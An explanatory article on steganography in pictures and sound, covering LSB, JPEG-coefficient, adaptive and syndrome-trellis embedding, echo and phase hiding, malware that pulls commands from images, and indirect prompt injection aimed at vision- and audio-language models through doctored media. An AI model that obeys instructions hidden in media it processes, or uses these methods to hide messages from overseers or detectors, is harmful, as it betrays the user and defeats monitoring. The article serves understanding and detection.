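# Instructions hidden in images and sound: how they are embedded, how they are detected, and where detection fails

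## Hidden messages, their carriers and their receivers

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph or a recording, so that nobody who looks or listens suspects a message is there. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes an ancient example from Herodotus, in which the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile plans from a text hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. The paper also sets out the vocabulary that researchers had agreed on at their first workshop on the subject. The innocent image or recording is the *cover*, the hidden message is the *payload*, and a cover that holds a payload is a *stego object*. *Steganalysis* is the practice of deciding whether an object carries a payload.

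For most of this history, people, and later programs, read hidden messages using a method they had been given in advance. AI models that accept images and sound may act on a hidden signal without being given that method.

### The prisoners' problem

Researchers still explain the subject with a story that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories put forward in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate prison cells and want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through the warden, Willie, who lets harmless letters through but will put both prisoners in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted. So they must hide their ciphertext in a letter that looks innocent, and they share a secret key that tells Bob where to look.

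Simmons had a real problem in mind. The US and the USSR wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report how many missiles there were but not where, and each side had to work out how the other might use its equipment to smuggle forbidden data past the monitors. That work was classified, and Anderson and Petitcolas describe the prison story as a ruse to get academics to think about the problem.

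Alice takes a cover *x*, a message *m* and a key *k* and computes a stego object *y* = Emb(*x*, *m*, *k*). Bob recovers the message as *m* = Ext(*y*, *k*). Willie has *y* and, by a convention borrowed from cryptography, is assumed to know how Emb and Ext work but not *k*. A method therefore doesn't count as safe if its safety depends on keeping the method itself secret.

A passive warden only inspects the letters, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Today the warden may be a company's mail filter or a social network's upload check. A network that recompresses every picture is an active warden even if nobody there is thinking about steganography.

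Three neighbouring techniques are easy to confuse with this one. Encryption conceals the content of a message and leaves it obvious that somebody sent one, which can be enough to do harm: a British police force found that criminals detected encrypted radio traffic nearby and reacted to it without understanding a word. (In practice Alice does both, encrypting first and then hiding the result.)

Watermarking embeds a mark in a film or a song to prove ownership or, with a different mark in each copy, to trace a leak. Margaret Thatcher apparently had her ministers' word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words so that leaks could be traced. The existence of a watermark does not have to be secret, so an opponent has to make the mark useless to defeat it. Steganography fails as soon as an opponent detects that there is a hidden message.

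An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from a model's gradients or answers, that steers the model's output. It need not encode any recoverable data. The classic use was to make a classifier mistake one object or word for another, but perturbations can also push a text-generating model towards a chosen response.

### How files store pictures and sound

A greyscale photograph is a table of whole numbers. Each pixel takes eight bits, so its value runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. In binary, the mid-grey value 154 is 10011010. The last digit is the least significant bit, or LSB, and flipping it turns 154 into 155, a difference too small to see. PNG compression is lossless, so it preserves every value exactly.

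A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. The encoder then divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a step of 12, a coefficient of 37.4 becomes 3, and the decoder turns it back into 36. The steps are largest for fine patterns, which people barely notice, so most of those coefficients become zero and take up almost no space. Rounding also changes the last digits of the pixel values, so converting a picture to JPEG destroys a message that Alice hid there. To send a JPEG, she hides her bits in the rounded coefficients instead.

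Suppose that Alice has an instruction of 40 characters. At eight bits per character, that makes 320 bits. Her cover is a greyscale image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, or 1,048,576 in all, and the *embedding rate*, the payload divided by the number of pixels, is

320 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0003 bits per pixel,

or one bit for roughly every 3,300 pixels. If she writes the bits into LSBs, about half of those already have the right value, so she alters some 160 pixels by a single step each. This is a small payload. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, a benchmark of hiding and detection methods, note that even one sentence can correspond to thousands of bits. But 40 characters are plenty for a web address or a short order.

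A digital recording is a row of samples, each a measurement of the sound wave at an instant. Compact discs use 44,100 samples a second for each channel, and speech systems often use 16,000. A 16-bit sample ranges from −32,768 to 32,767, so a change of one step is a far smaller share of the full range than in an 8-bit pixel. Alice could hide her 320 bits in ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second, at a rate of 0.002 bits per sample. WAV files normally keep the samples exactly.

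MP3 and similar formats compress sound roughly as JPEG compresses pictures. They convert short stretches into frequencies and round the result, most coarsely where the ear won't notice the loss. They rely on *masking*, in which a loud tone makes a quieter one close to it in frequency inaudible, and a loud sound covers faint ones just before and after it. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that masking can also hide a message, because a mark can be just strong enough for the encoder to keep and still too weak for anyone to hear.

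### How a model takes them in

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Before the image reaches the model, software decodes the file into pixel values and resizes the picture. One common configuration uses 336 by 336 pixels, though many newer models accept larger pictures or cut them into tiles. The software then normalises the values by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed spread, so that they lie around zero. Next, the image encoder cuts the picture into square patches. At 336 by 336 pixels, patches of 14 by 14 pixels form a grid of 24 × 24 = 576. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. A last layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for pieces of words, so that picture and text form one sequence.

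Shrinking the picture from 1024 to 336 pixels a side usually destroys Alice's 320 bits, because it merges about nine pixels into one. If one of the nine has changed by one step, their average moves by about a ninth of a step, which rounding usually removes. Even if a model takes the picture at full size, it has no component that collects last digits in an order set by a secret key. To reach the model itself, a signal must survive the resizing and alter the patch vectors.

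For sound, earlier systems transcribed speech and gave the language model only the text. An audio-language model takes the sound directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort current designs by the form in which the sound arrives:

- *Continuous features.* The software typically slices the recording into overlapping windows of some 25 milliseconds and measures the energy at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a chart of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. An encoder turns it into vectors, and an adapter fits those to the language model's own.
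- *Discrete tokens.* The system compares the features of each short stretch with a fixed codebook and passes on only the number of the closest entry. The language model's vocabulary includes these numbers alongside its pieces of words.
- *Hybrid.* The model receives both, since tokens are compact and continuous features preserve more acoustic detail.

In a voice chat, the user's spoken request and the recording they want the model to examine may arrive on the same audio channel, with no separate signal to tell them apart.

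### A receiver with an extractor

In security reports, Bob is often a piece of malware with the Ext function built in. Trend Micro's *Malicious Memes that Communicate with Malware* describes a simple case in which somebody posted two memes from a Twitter account on October 25 and 26, 2018. Malware already running on victims' machines downloaded the pictures, searched them for a command beginning with a slash, and found "/print". This command made the malware take a screenshot, look up a server address on the text-sharing site Pastebin, and send the screenshot to that address. Other commands made it list the running processes or copy the clipboard. The Pastebin address belonged to a private network, and Trend Micro thought it might be a placeholder, so the operation may have been unfinished.

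The payload in those memes is six characters, or 48 bits at eight bits per character. Anyone watching the network would have seen the infected machine visiting Twitter and loading pictures. Twitter had taken the account offline by December 13.

Other malware families also receive commands through image files, some without changing the pixels. *Data Obfuscation*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists HAMMERTOSS, whose operators append commands to image files, and LunarWeb, which can receive commands in the structure of JPEG and GIF files. Checking the file format may expose such data without any analysis of the picture.

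More recent cases tend to hide whole programs. *ClickFix Gets Creative*, an analysis by the security company Huntress, describes attacks from October 2025 that begin with a web page that imitates a robot check or a Windows update and persuades the visitor to paste a command. After several stages, a loader decrypts a PNG image embedded in it, reads the red value of every pixel, and undoes a simple scrambling to get one byte of program code per pixel. This rate of 8 bits per pixel is about 26,000 times that of Alice's message. A close look at the picture would very likely expose the payload, but the loader keeps the picture encrypted until it is needed. The method is meant to get past virus scanners that search for known code.

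Espionage groups also use the method. A campaign against countries in Central and Eastern Europe came to light in January 2026. In *APT28 Leverages CVE-2026-21509 in Operation Neusploit*, Singh and Tay (2026) attribute it with high confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia. According to The Hacker News (2026), one component, a loader, assembles its next program from pieces scattered across an image named SplashScreen.png and runs it entirely in memory. Trellix, a security company, found a complete PNG decoder inside the loader. The Hacker News also describes an attack on Linux and macOS machines that began with code hidden in audio.

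In all these cases the image or recording does nothing on its own. An attacker must first get an extractor onto the victim's machine, and defenders can detect that program by its behaviour. Trend Micro says its products blocked the 2018 malware this way. Capturing the extractor also usually gives defenders the key to the hidden message. Huntress read the key out of the loader and rebuilt the extraction step.

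### A receiver without one

A general-purpose model shares no key with the attacker and has no extractor for a defender to find. It can still be a receiver because it follows instructions and gets them through the same input as the material it works on. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places an instruction in material that a user asks the model to process, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting recording, unaware that another participant has doctored the sound.

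Chen and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, meaning that the attacker is a third party who can tamper with the recording but can neither see nor change what the user types or says. They use *direct* prompt injection for attacks by the user, who controls the whole input, as in a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. Hiding matters far more in the indirect case because the attacker must get the signal past a person who may be listening. The damage depends on what the model can do, and some commercial voice agents can operate other software on a spoken request.

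### Measuring hiding and detection

A detector usually gives each object a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which an object counts as stego. The *false-alarm rate* P<sub>FA</sub> is the share of innocent covers that land above the threshold. The *missed-detection rate* P<sub>MD</sub> is the share of stego objects that land below it. *Detection error* is the average of the two at the best threshold,

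P<sub>E</sub> = min ½ (P<sub>FA</sub> + P<sub>MD</sub>),

so that 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, is the probability that a randomly chosen stego object scores higher than a randomly chosen cover; here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged objects that carry a payload and the share of stego objects that the detector flags. Sun and colleagues use it as their main measure, on test sets with equal numbers of covers and stego images. On such a set, a program that flags every image scores 0.67, so a detector with an F1 of 0.6 may be useless.

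*PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how close a stego image is to its cover, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log<sub>10</sub> (255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between their pixel values. Higher means closer. Alice's 160 changed pixels give about 86 decibels. When Sun and colleagues tested methods that hide one whole picture inside another, the best reached 44 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about one and a half steps in every value. People do not see a change of that size, yet the strongest detectors in the same tests caught nearly all of those images.

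## Hiding bits in pixels and JPEG coefficients

Alice's simplest method is *LSB replacement*. The key she shares with Bob fixes an order of pixels, and she overwrites the last digit of each pixel in turn with the next bit of her message. For a pixel *x* and a message bit *m*, Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, gives the rule as

*y* = *x* + *m* − (*x* mod 2),

where *x* mod 2 is the remainder after division by two, which is the last binary digit. Suppose that the first four pixels are 154, 155, 87 and 200 and the message begins 1, 1, 0, 0. The 154 becomes 155 and the 87 becomes 86. The other two already end in the right digit, so they stay as they are. Bob visits the pixels in the same order and reads off the digits.

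The longest message that fits has one bit for every pixel. Alice encrypts it first, so its bits look like coin tosses, and about half of them match the digits already there. The other half of the pixels change by exactly one. The mean squared error is therefore 0.5, and

PSNR = 10 log<sub>10</sub> (255² / 0.5) ≈ 51 decibels,

which is 7 decibels better than the best of the picture-hiding methods that Sun and colleagues tested. Nobody can see this, and in most photographs the last digits already look random because of noise from the camera. Overexposed areas are an exception. If every pixel of a white sky is 255, replacement turns half of them into 254, and a picture of the last digits alone shows speckle where there was an even surface.

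A worse flaw of LSB replacement is that even values can only stay the same or rise by one, and odd values can only stay the same or fall by one, so 154 may become 155 but never 153. Values therefore change only within the pairs 154–155, 156–157 and so on, and the number of pixels in each pair stays the same. No camera produces this pattern, and accurate statistical tests use it to detect hidden data.

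*LSB matching*, also called ±1 embedding, removes the asymmetry. When a pixel's last bit doesn't match the message, Alice adds or subtracts one at random, so 154 becomes 153 or 155. (At 0 and 255, only one of these changes is possible.) Bob reads the message as before and the mean squared error is still 0.5, but Filler describes the method as much harder to detect. The message can also be longer if Bob instead reads the remainder after division by three. Each pixel can then encode one of three symbols by going down, staying the same or going up, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per pixel.

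### Working in JPEG coefficients

In a JPEG, Alice has to use the rounded coefficients. For a block of pixel values P<sub>ij</sub>, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 7, Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, write the discrete cosine transform as

C<sub>kl</sub> = ¼ w<sub>k</sub> w<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>ij</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> cos(πk(2i+1)/16) cos(πl(2j+1)/16),

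where w<sub>0</sub> is 1/√2 and the other weights are 1. For k = l = 0 both cosines equal 1, and the coefficient is eight times the average brightness of the block. This one is the DC coefficient. The other 63, the AC coefficients, measure patterns of increasing fineness.

Changing a rounded coefficient by one changes the value it represents by one step *q*, and the decoder spreads this change over all 64 pixels. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so the total squared error is *q*². With a step of 12, the error is 144, the same as changing 144 separate pixels by one, so Alice has good reason to make few changes in a JPEG.

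*JSteg* applies LSB replacement to JPEG coefficients but skips every 0 and 1. Most coefficients are 0, and changing them would add fine patterns where the picture had none. JSteg skips 1s because Bob ignores 0s when reading the message, so he would miss any bit that turned a 1 into a 0. JSteg has the same weakness as LSB replacement in pixels, because values change only within fixed pairs, such as 2 and 3 or 4 and 5.

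Westfeld designed *F5* to avoid this. It uses the non-zero AC coefficients, and when one carries the wrong bit, F5 moves it one step towards zero. The distribution of coefficient values then looks much like that of the same photograph saved at a slightly lower quality. Odd positive coefficients stand for 1 and even ones for 0, while for negative coefficients the meaning is reversed. Without the reversal there would be too many 1s, because +1 and −1 are the most common non-zero values.

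In an example from Filler, the non-zero coefficients are 5, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and the message is 0, 1, 1, 1. The 5 becomes 4, the 2 becomes 1, and the 3 is already right. The −1 stands for 0, but the message needs a 1. Moving the −1 towards zero makes it 0, so it drops out of the sequence Bob reads, and Alice has to send the same bit again in the next coefficient, where −3 becomes −2. Researchers call this *shrinkage*. It happens often, because so many coefficients are +1 or −1, and each time Alice changes a coefficient without sending a bit.

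### Fewer changes for the same message

F5 also introduced *matrix embedding*, which Crandall had proposed in 1998, to practical steganography. Ordinary replacement hides three bits in three pixels and changes 1.5 of them on average, while matrix embedding hides the same bits in seven pixels or coefficients and changes at most one.

Take seven pixels with the values 155, 86, 201, 33, 140, 92 and 79. Their last digits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Number the positions from 1 to 7 in binary, from 001 to 111, and add up the positions whose digit is 1, column by column and without carrying. These are positions 1, 3, 4 and 7:

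001 + 011 + 100 + 111 = 001.

Bob would read 001. Suppose Alice wants to send 110. The two differ in all three places, so the difference is 111, or 7 in decimal, and she changes the seventh pixel from 79 to 78. Bob now adds 001 + 011 + 100 and gets 110. The method works for any message because each difference from 001 to 111 is the number of a pixel, and if the difference is 000, she changes nothing.

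One three-bit message in eight needs no change, so three bits take 7/8 of a change on average. That is 3.4 bits per change, against 2 for ordinary replacement, but the embedding rate falls to 3/7 of a bit per pixel. Longer groups carry more bits per change at a still lower rate, because *k* bits in 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 pixels need at most one change. Alice's message of 320 bits leaves most of her image unused, so she can send 15 bits at a time in groups of 32,767 pixels. She needs 22 groups, which fit into 1024 by 1024 pixels, and makes at most 22 changes, where ordinary replacement needs about 160.

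These codes still change more pixels than necessary. To hide 3/7 of a bit per pixel, the seven-pixel code changes 12.5 per cent of the pixels on average, but the theoretical minimum is about 8.8 per cent.

Matrix embedding does not stop shrinkage. A later version of F5, called nsF5, stops it with *wet paper codes*, in which Alice marks some elements as "wet" and never changes them. Bob reads the message by combining all the AC coefficients, including zeros, according to a table he generates from the key. Alice treats this as a set of equations whose unknowns are the coefficients she is willing to change. Bob doesn't need to know which coefficients were wet, so it no longer matters if one becomes zero.

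### Choosing where to make the changes

So far we have treated every change as equally risky. In the example with seven pixels, Alice could also produce the difference 111 by changing pixels 1 and 6 together, or 2 and 5, or 3 and 4. If pixel 7 lies in a clear sky and pixels 3 and 4 lie in grass, changing both 3 and 4 may be safer than changing 7 alone.

Kim used this freedom in JPEGs for which Alice still has the uncompressed original. If a coefficient was 3.49 before rounding, the encoder stores 3 with an error of 0.49, and storing 4 instead raises the error only to 0.51. Alice picks the combination of changes that adds the least error. The warden cannot repeat her calculation because he doesn't have the original.

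*Adaptive embedding* generalises this. Alice assigns each pixel a distortion value ρ<sub>i</sub> for a change of one step up or down, then tries to minimise the total over all changed pixels for a given payload. The distortion is *additive*, meaning that the value for one change does not depend on whether neighbouring pixels also change.

The best solution has a simple form. Suppose that a pixel rises with probability *p* and falls with probability *p*. On average it can carry

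−2*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − 2*p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − 2*p*)

bits, at an expected cost of 2*p*ρ. At the optimum, a little extra payload must cost the same in every pixel, since otherwise Alice could move some of it from an expensive pixel to a cheap one. Setting the ratio of the two derivatives equal everywhere gives ln((1 − 2*p*)/*p*) = λρ, and therefore

*p* = exp(−λρ) / (1 + 2 exp(−λρ)),

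where λ is one number for the whole image. A large λ means few changes and a small payload, so a program can find the right value by trial, raising or lowering λ until the pixels together carry the message.

If half of an image is foliage, with a cost of 2 per change, and half is sky, with a cost of 6, then with λ set to 1, adaptive embedding changes each foliage pixel with a probability of 21 per cent and each sky pixel with a probability of half a per cent. A foliage pixel carries 0.96 bits and a sky pixel 0.05 bits, so the average is half a bit per pixel, with 95 per cent of the payload in the foliage. A method that treats all pixels alike could send the same payload by changing only 8.5 per cent of the pixels, against 10.9 per cent here, but its expected cost would be about 50 per cent higher because half of its changes would fall in the sky.

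The advantage shrinks as the message grows. Near the maximum of 1.58 bits per pixel, λ approaches zero, and each pixel's value is about equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same, whatever its embedding cost.

### Syndrome-trellis codes

The formula gives the probabilities, but Alice still has to choose changes that encode her message. Bob must be able to read the message without knowing the costs, which she computed from a cover he never sees. Filler, Judas and Fridrich solved this problem for any additive cost in *Minimizing Additive Distortion in Steganography Using Syndrome-Trellis Codes* (2011).

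As in matrix embedding, each message bit is the *parity* of the last digits of certain pixels, which is 0 if the number of 1s among them is even and 1 if it is odd. In a syndrome-trellis code, the pixels in each group are close together in the order set by the key, and the groups overlap. In a very small code, the second message bit might be the parity of pixels 1, 2 and 3, and the third that of pixels 3, 4 and 5. If both bits are wrong, changing pixel 3 corrects both. If only the second is wrong but a change to pixel 2 would be too easy to detect, Alice can change pixel 3 and then repair the third bit by changing pixel 4.

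A real image offers too many such combinations to try them all. Instead, the program goes through the pixels in order and considers two choices for each: leaving it unchanged, at no cost, or changing it, at a cost specific to that pixel. When several sequences of choices give the same values for the parities that are still incomplete, the program keeps only the one with the lowest total cost, because the others can't be part of the best solution. Once it has processed the last pixel that affects a message bit, it also drops every sequence that gets that bit wrong. At the end, it traces the lowest-cost remaining sequence back to the start. This procedure is the *Viterbi algorithm*, which engineers also use to correct errors in radio signals.

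If ten message bits can be incomplete at once, the program keeps track of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations at each pixel. The work grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but it doubles with each additional bit that can be incomplete. Allowing more incomplete bits brings the total distortion closer to the theoretical minimum, as close as Alice likes if she accepts a longer computation. Filler and colleagues needed between one and five seconds per cover on a single processor core. For changes of plus or minus one, they apply the code twice, once to each of the last two binary digits of the pixels. They handle wet pixels by assigning an extremely high distortion to changing them.

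Researchers testing a new set of embedding costs often skip the coding step. Instead, they change pixels at random with the optimal probabilities and measure how well a detector finds the changes. The published figures are therefore for an ideal encoder, which is slightly harder to detect than a real one.

### How the methods set their costs

Once the coding problem was solved, designers could concentrate on setting the cost of each change. No formula converts a change into a risk of detection, and Filler and colleagues write that the relationship between the two is "far from clear". In their JPEG tests, two of four ways of setting costs from the uncompressed original did worse than nsF5, which does not use the original.

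Holub and colleagues found how such a failure can happen. When a coefficient lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, rounding it up or down gives the same error, so a cost based on the difference between the two errors is zero. At high JPEG quality, these coefficients are concentrated in four of the 64 patterns. The embedding program therefore concentrated its changes there, and detectors that keep separate statistics for each pattern could detect them even at small payloads. Holub and colleagues largely fixed the problem by forbidding changes to the halfway coefficients in those four patterns.

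For pixels, the best-known methods approach the costs in different ways.

*HUGO*, which Pevný, Filler and Bas developed as the target for a 2010 contest in detecting hidden messages, compares statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels before and after a change. It gives the most weight to combinations of differences that are common in the picture. A related design by Filler and colleagues heavily penalises changes that disturb a line of four nearly equal pixels. A photograph contains many such lines, so the warden can learn from plenty of examples what they normally look like.

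*S-UNIWARD* passes the image through three filters that respond to horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Each filter gives a value W at every point, called a wavelet coefficient, which is near zero where the image is smooth in that direction. The cost of a change is the sum of the relative changes in all these values:

Σ |W(cover) − W(stego)| / (σ + |W(cover)|),

where σ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If σ is 1 and a change shifts a coefficient by 0.5, this adds 0.25 to the cost when the coefficient was 1, and only 0.012 when it was 40. Along a clean edge, such as the side of a building, the values are large across the edge but small along it, and the small ones keep the cost high. Only in texture are all three large. An older method called WOW follows the same idea with a different formula.

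This sum is not additive across pixels, because neighbouring pixels affect the same coefficients. S-UNIWARD therefore calculates the distortion from changing each pixel as if it were the only one to change. J-UNIWARD does the same for JPEGs by decompressing the picture and measuring how a change to one rounded coefficient affects the wavelet values. UERD is a simpler alternative for JPEGs. It uses only the step size and the total size of the coefficients in a block, as *New Design Paradigm of Distortion Cost Function for Efficient JPEG Steganography* (2019) explains.

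*HILL* needs just three filters and a division. The first filter multiplies a pixel and its eight neighbours by

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |

and adds the results. Every row and column sums to zero, so a flat area gives zero, and so does a perfectly straight horizontal or vertical edge. HILL ignores the sign of the result, averages it over 3 by 3 pixels and takes the reciprocal, so that little detail means a high cost. Finally it averages these costs over 15 by 15 pixels. This last step lowers the cost of a smooth spot within a busy area and raises that of an isolated speck in a smooth one, which gathers the changes in large textured regions. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) calls the method "empirical and naive", but *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples* (2018) rates it above both WOW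 and S-UNIWARD.

*MiPOD* has a firmer theoretical basis. It models what remains of each pixel after the predictable content is removed as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates the strength of the noise at that pixel. From this model it derives the change probabilities that are hardest to detect, then converts them to costs by rearranging the earlier formula to λρ = ln(1/*p* − 2). *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* uses a simplified version in which a one-step change costs 1/(2σ²), where σ here is the standard deviation of the noise. The cost therefore falls from 0.5 where σ is 1 to 0.005 where σ is 10. According to *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, MiPOD performs about as well as HILL when a smoothing step like HILL's is added.

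All of them hide the payload in texture because detectors predict each pixel from its neighbours and examine the error. In a clear sky the prediction is nearly exact, so a change of one step stands out, whereas in gravel or leaves the prediction is often wrong by ten steps or more. *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain* (2016) says the cost is high where a model describes the image well and low where no model does. A picture of a blank wall is therefore a poor cover, however carefully Alice sets her costs.

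Holub and colleagues warn that optimising costs too closely against one detector's statistics can make the hidden message easier to detect if the warden measures something else.

### Costs written by a language model

People designed all these cost functions by hand, and others have since trained neural networks on large collections of images to produce costs. In *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, Wu and Wang (December 2025) instead gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, the code of an existing cost function and asked it to write an improved one.

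Each request produced four candidates. Three copies of SRNet, a neural network that detects hidden messages, scored the candidates that ran without errors, and the better candidates became the starting point for further requests. Every few rounds, Wu and Wang trained a new SRNet to detect messages hidden with each promising candidate, since a cost function may evade an old detector only because the detector hasn't seen it before. They ran separate searches starting from WOW, HILL and S-UNIWARD. The table shows SRNet's detection error for the originals and for the versions the search produced, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

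| Cost function | 0.1 bits per pixel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 0.2640 | 0.1800 | 0.1361 | 0.1053 |
| WOW, evolved | 0.2911 | 0.2180 | 0.1695 | 0.1385 |
| S-UNIWARD | 0.3245 | 0.2169 | 0.1573 | 0.1139 |
| S-UNIWARD, evolved | 0.3376 | 0.2309 | 0.1709 | 0.1245 |
| HILL | 0.3449 | 0.2596 | 0.2063 | 0.1574 |
| HILL, evolved | 0.3559 | 0.2700 | 0.2241 | 0.1654 |

Every evolved version is harder to detect than its original, but mostly by about one percentage point. WOW improved the most, with new filters and a ban on changing the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest distortion scores, though it is still easier to detect than the original HILL. The evolved HILL only replaces the final average over 15 by 15 pixels with a smoother one over 25 by 25 that gives more weight to the centre. This result is interesting because the search found the change with little human knowledge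 of steganography, although an expert could have tried it quickly.

The test was also narrow. Wu and Wang used images of only 256 by 256 pixels, simulated the embedding, and used SRNet both to choose the winning functions and to evaluate them. They left MiPOD out of the comparison and acknowledge that their functions do not yet surpass all existing ones.

In the table, message size affects detection error more than the choice of costs does. Going from 0.4 to 0.1 bits per pixel more than doubles the detection error of every method, while the largest gain from a language model is about 0.04. Alice's short instruction, at 0.0003 bits per pixel, is more than 300 times smaller than the smallest payload Wu and Wang tried.

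### What destroys the payload

These methods assume a passive warden. Filler says so explicitly and adds that hiding data from an active one is closer to watermarking.

Rescaling a picture, as a vision-language model's software does to shrink it, averages the pixel values and loses their last digits. It also changes the number of pixels, so Bob's key points him to the wrong places.

Recompression destroys a payload hidden in pixels, and it also damages one hidden in JPEG coefficients if the new step sizes differ from the old ones. With a step of 12, a rounded coefficient of 3 stands for 36. Recompressing with a step of 10 turns it into 3.6, which rounds to 4, so the hidden bit flips. A coefficient of 2 stands for 24, which becomes 2.4 and rounds back to 2, so its bit survives. Bob can't tell which bits have changed.

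Cropping an uncompressed picture moves the remaining pixels but doesn't change their values. If somebody cuts off the top row, every pixel shifts by one place in Bob's numbering. He could try different shifts until the text made sense, but he would still lack the removed pixels. In a JPEG, a cut that is not a multiple of eight pixels also moves the grid of blocks, so saving the picture again produces different coefficients.

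Efficient codes make this fragility worse. With plain LSB replacement, one damaged pixel corrupts one bit. In the seven-pixel code, it changes the whole group's sum, and damage to pixel 7 flips all three bits. In a syndrome-trellis code with ten overlapping parities, one damaged pixel can flip up to ten bits. Alice could add an error-correcting code, but the extra bits would enlarge her payload and make it easier to detect.

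## Hiding bits in sound

LSB replacement works on sound just as it does on pixels, and the mean squared error is again 0.5. The loudest pure tone that 16-bit samples can hold has a mean square of 32,768² / 2, so the noise lies

10 log<sub>10</sub> ((32,768² / 2) / 0.5) ≈ 90 decibels

below it. If somebody plays that tone at an uncomfortably loud 90 decibels, the noise comes out at about 0 decibels, near the limit of human hearing. One channel at CD quality carries 44,100 bits a second this way, so Alice's 320-bit instruction takes up about 7 milliseconds. If she overwrites the last four digits instead, she gets 176,400 bits a second, enough to hide one song as an MP3 inside another while it plays. The noise then rises to 71 decibels below the loudest tone.

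Bender, Gruhl and Morimoto (1995), in *Techniques for data hiding*, were more worried about the noise, which they expected to be audible unless the recording had something to cover it, such as the crowd at a sports event. They also found the method fragile, because channel noise or resampling destroys the message. Alice can protect her bits by repeating them, but this cuts the data rate by a factor of ten to a hundred. They considered the method useful only where a recording stays digital from end to end.

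The alternatives they developed give up almost all of this capacity in exchange for a better chance of survival.

### Phase coding

Any short stretch of sound is a sum of pure waves. Each wave has a strength and a *phase*, the point in its cycle where it starts. People are very poor at hearing absolute phase, but they notice when the phases of different frequencies shift relative to each other, which makes a recording sound as if it came from inside a barrel.

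In phase coding, Alice cuts the recording into segments, computes the strength and phase of every frequency in each, and notes how much each phase changes from one segment to the next. Then she replaces the phases in the first segment with values that stand for her bits, and rebuilds all later phases by adding the changes she noted. Every later segment shifts along with the first, so there is no audible break. Bob reads the bits from the first segment's phases, so he needs to know where that segment starts and how long it is.

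Neighbouring frequencies must shift together to avoid the barrel effect, so each bit takes up a group of them. Bender and colleagues used 128 frequencies per bit for recordings with a quiet background, which gave 8 bits a second. They used 32 to 64 per bit where the background was noisy, which gave 16 to 32 bits a second. At 8 bits a second, Alice's instruction takes 40 seconds of audio.

Compression is also a problem for data hidden in phase. People hardly hear phase, so encoders aren't designed to preserve it closely, and Bender and colleagues warn that MPEG audio compression corrupts it considerably.

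### Echo hiding

An echo that follows a sound by about a thousandth of a second does not register as an echo. Listeners hear a slightly richer sound, like that of a voice in a room. Alice can therefore add a faint copy of the recording to itself and let the delay carry the bit:

*y*[*n*] = *x*[*n*] + α *x*[*n* − *d*],

where α is the strength of the echo and *d* is one of two delays, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.

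Suppose the delays are 44 and 57 samples, or 1.0 and 1.3 milliseconds at 44,100 samples a second, and α is 0.4. To send a 1, Alice takes each sample in the segment and adds 0.4 times the sample 57 places earlier. If a sample is 1,000 and the earlier one is 500, the new value is 1,200, a change of 200 steps, compared with one step for LSB replacement.

Bob doesn't have the original to subtract, but he can find the echo because it strengthens some frequencies and weakens others at regular intervals, in this case about every 770 hertz. He computes the spectrum of the segment and takes its logarithm, which turns the echo's effect from a multiplication into an addition. He then applies an inverse Fourier transform to find the regular ripples in the logarithm. The result is the *cepstrum*, in which an echo of strength α adds a peak of about α/2 at the delay *d*.

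In the example, the peak is 0.2. The speech itself might contribute 0.03 at 44 samples and −0.02 at 57. Bob finds 0.03 at the first delay and 0.18 at the second, so he reads a 1. In *Method and apparatus for echo data hiding in audio signals*, a patent held by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bender, Gruhl and Morimoto also compute the autocorrelation of the cepstrum to combine the repeated peaks of an echo, then compare its values at the two delays.

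For a longer message, Alice makes two copies of the recording, one with each echo, and fades between them from segment to segment so that the change of delay isn't audible. With segments of a sixteenth of a second, 320 bits take 20 seconds. Shorter segments carry more bits but give Bob less sound for measuring each peak. If somebody trims the recording by anything other than a whole number of segments, each of Bob's segments straddles two of Alice's. The patent suggests embedding a known code in part of the recording to help him find the right starting point.

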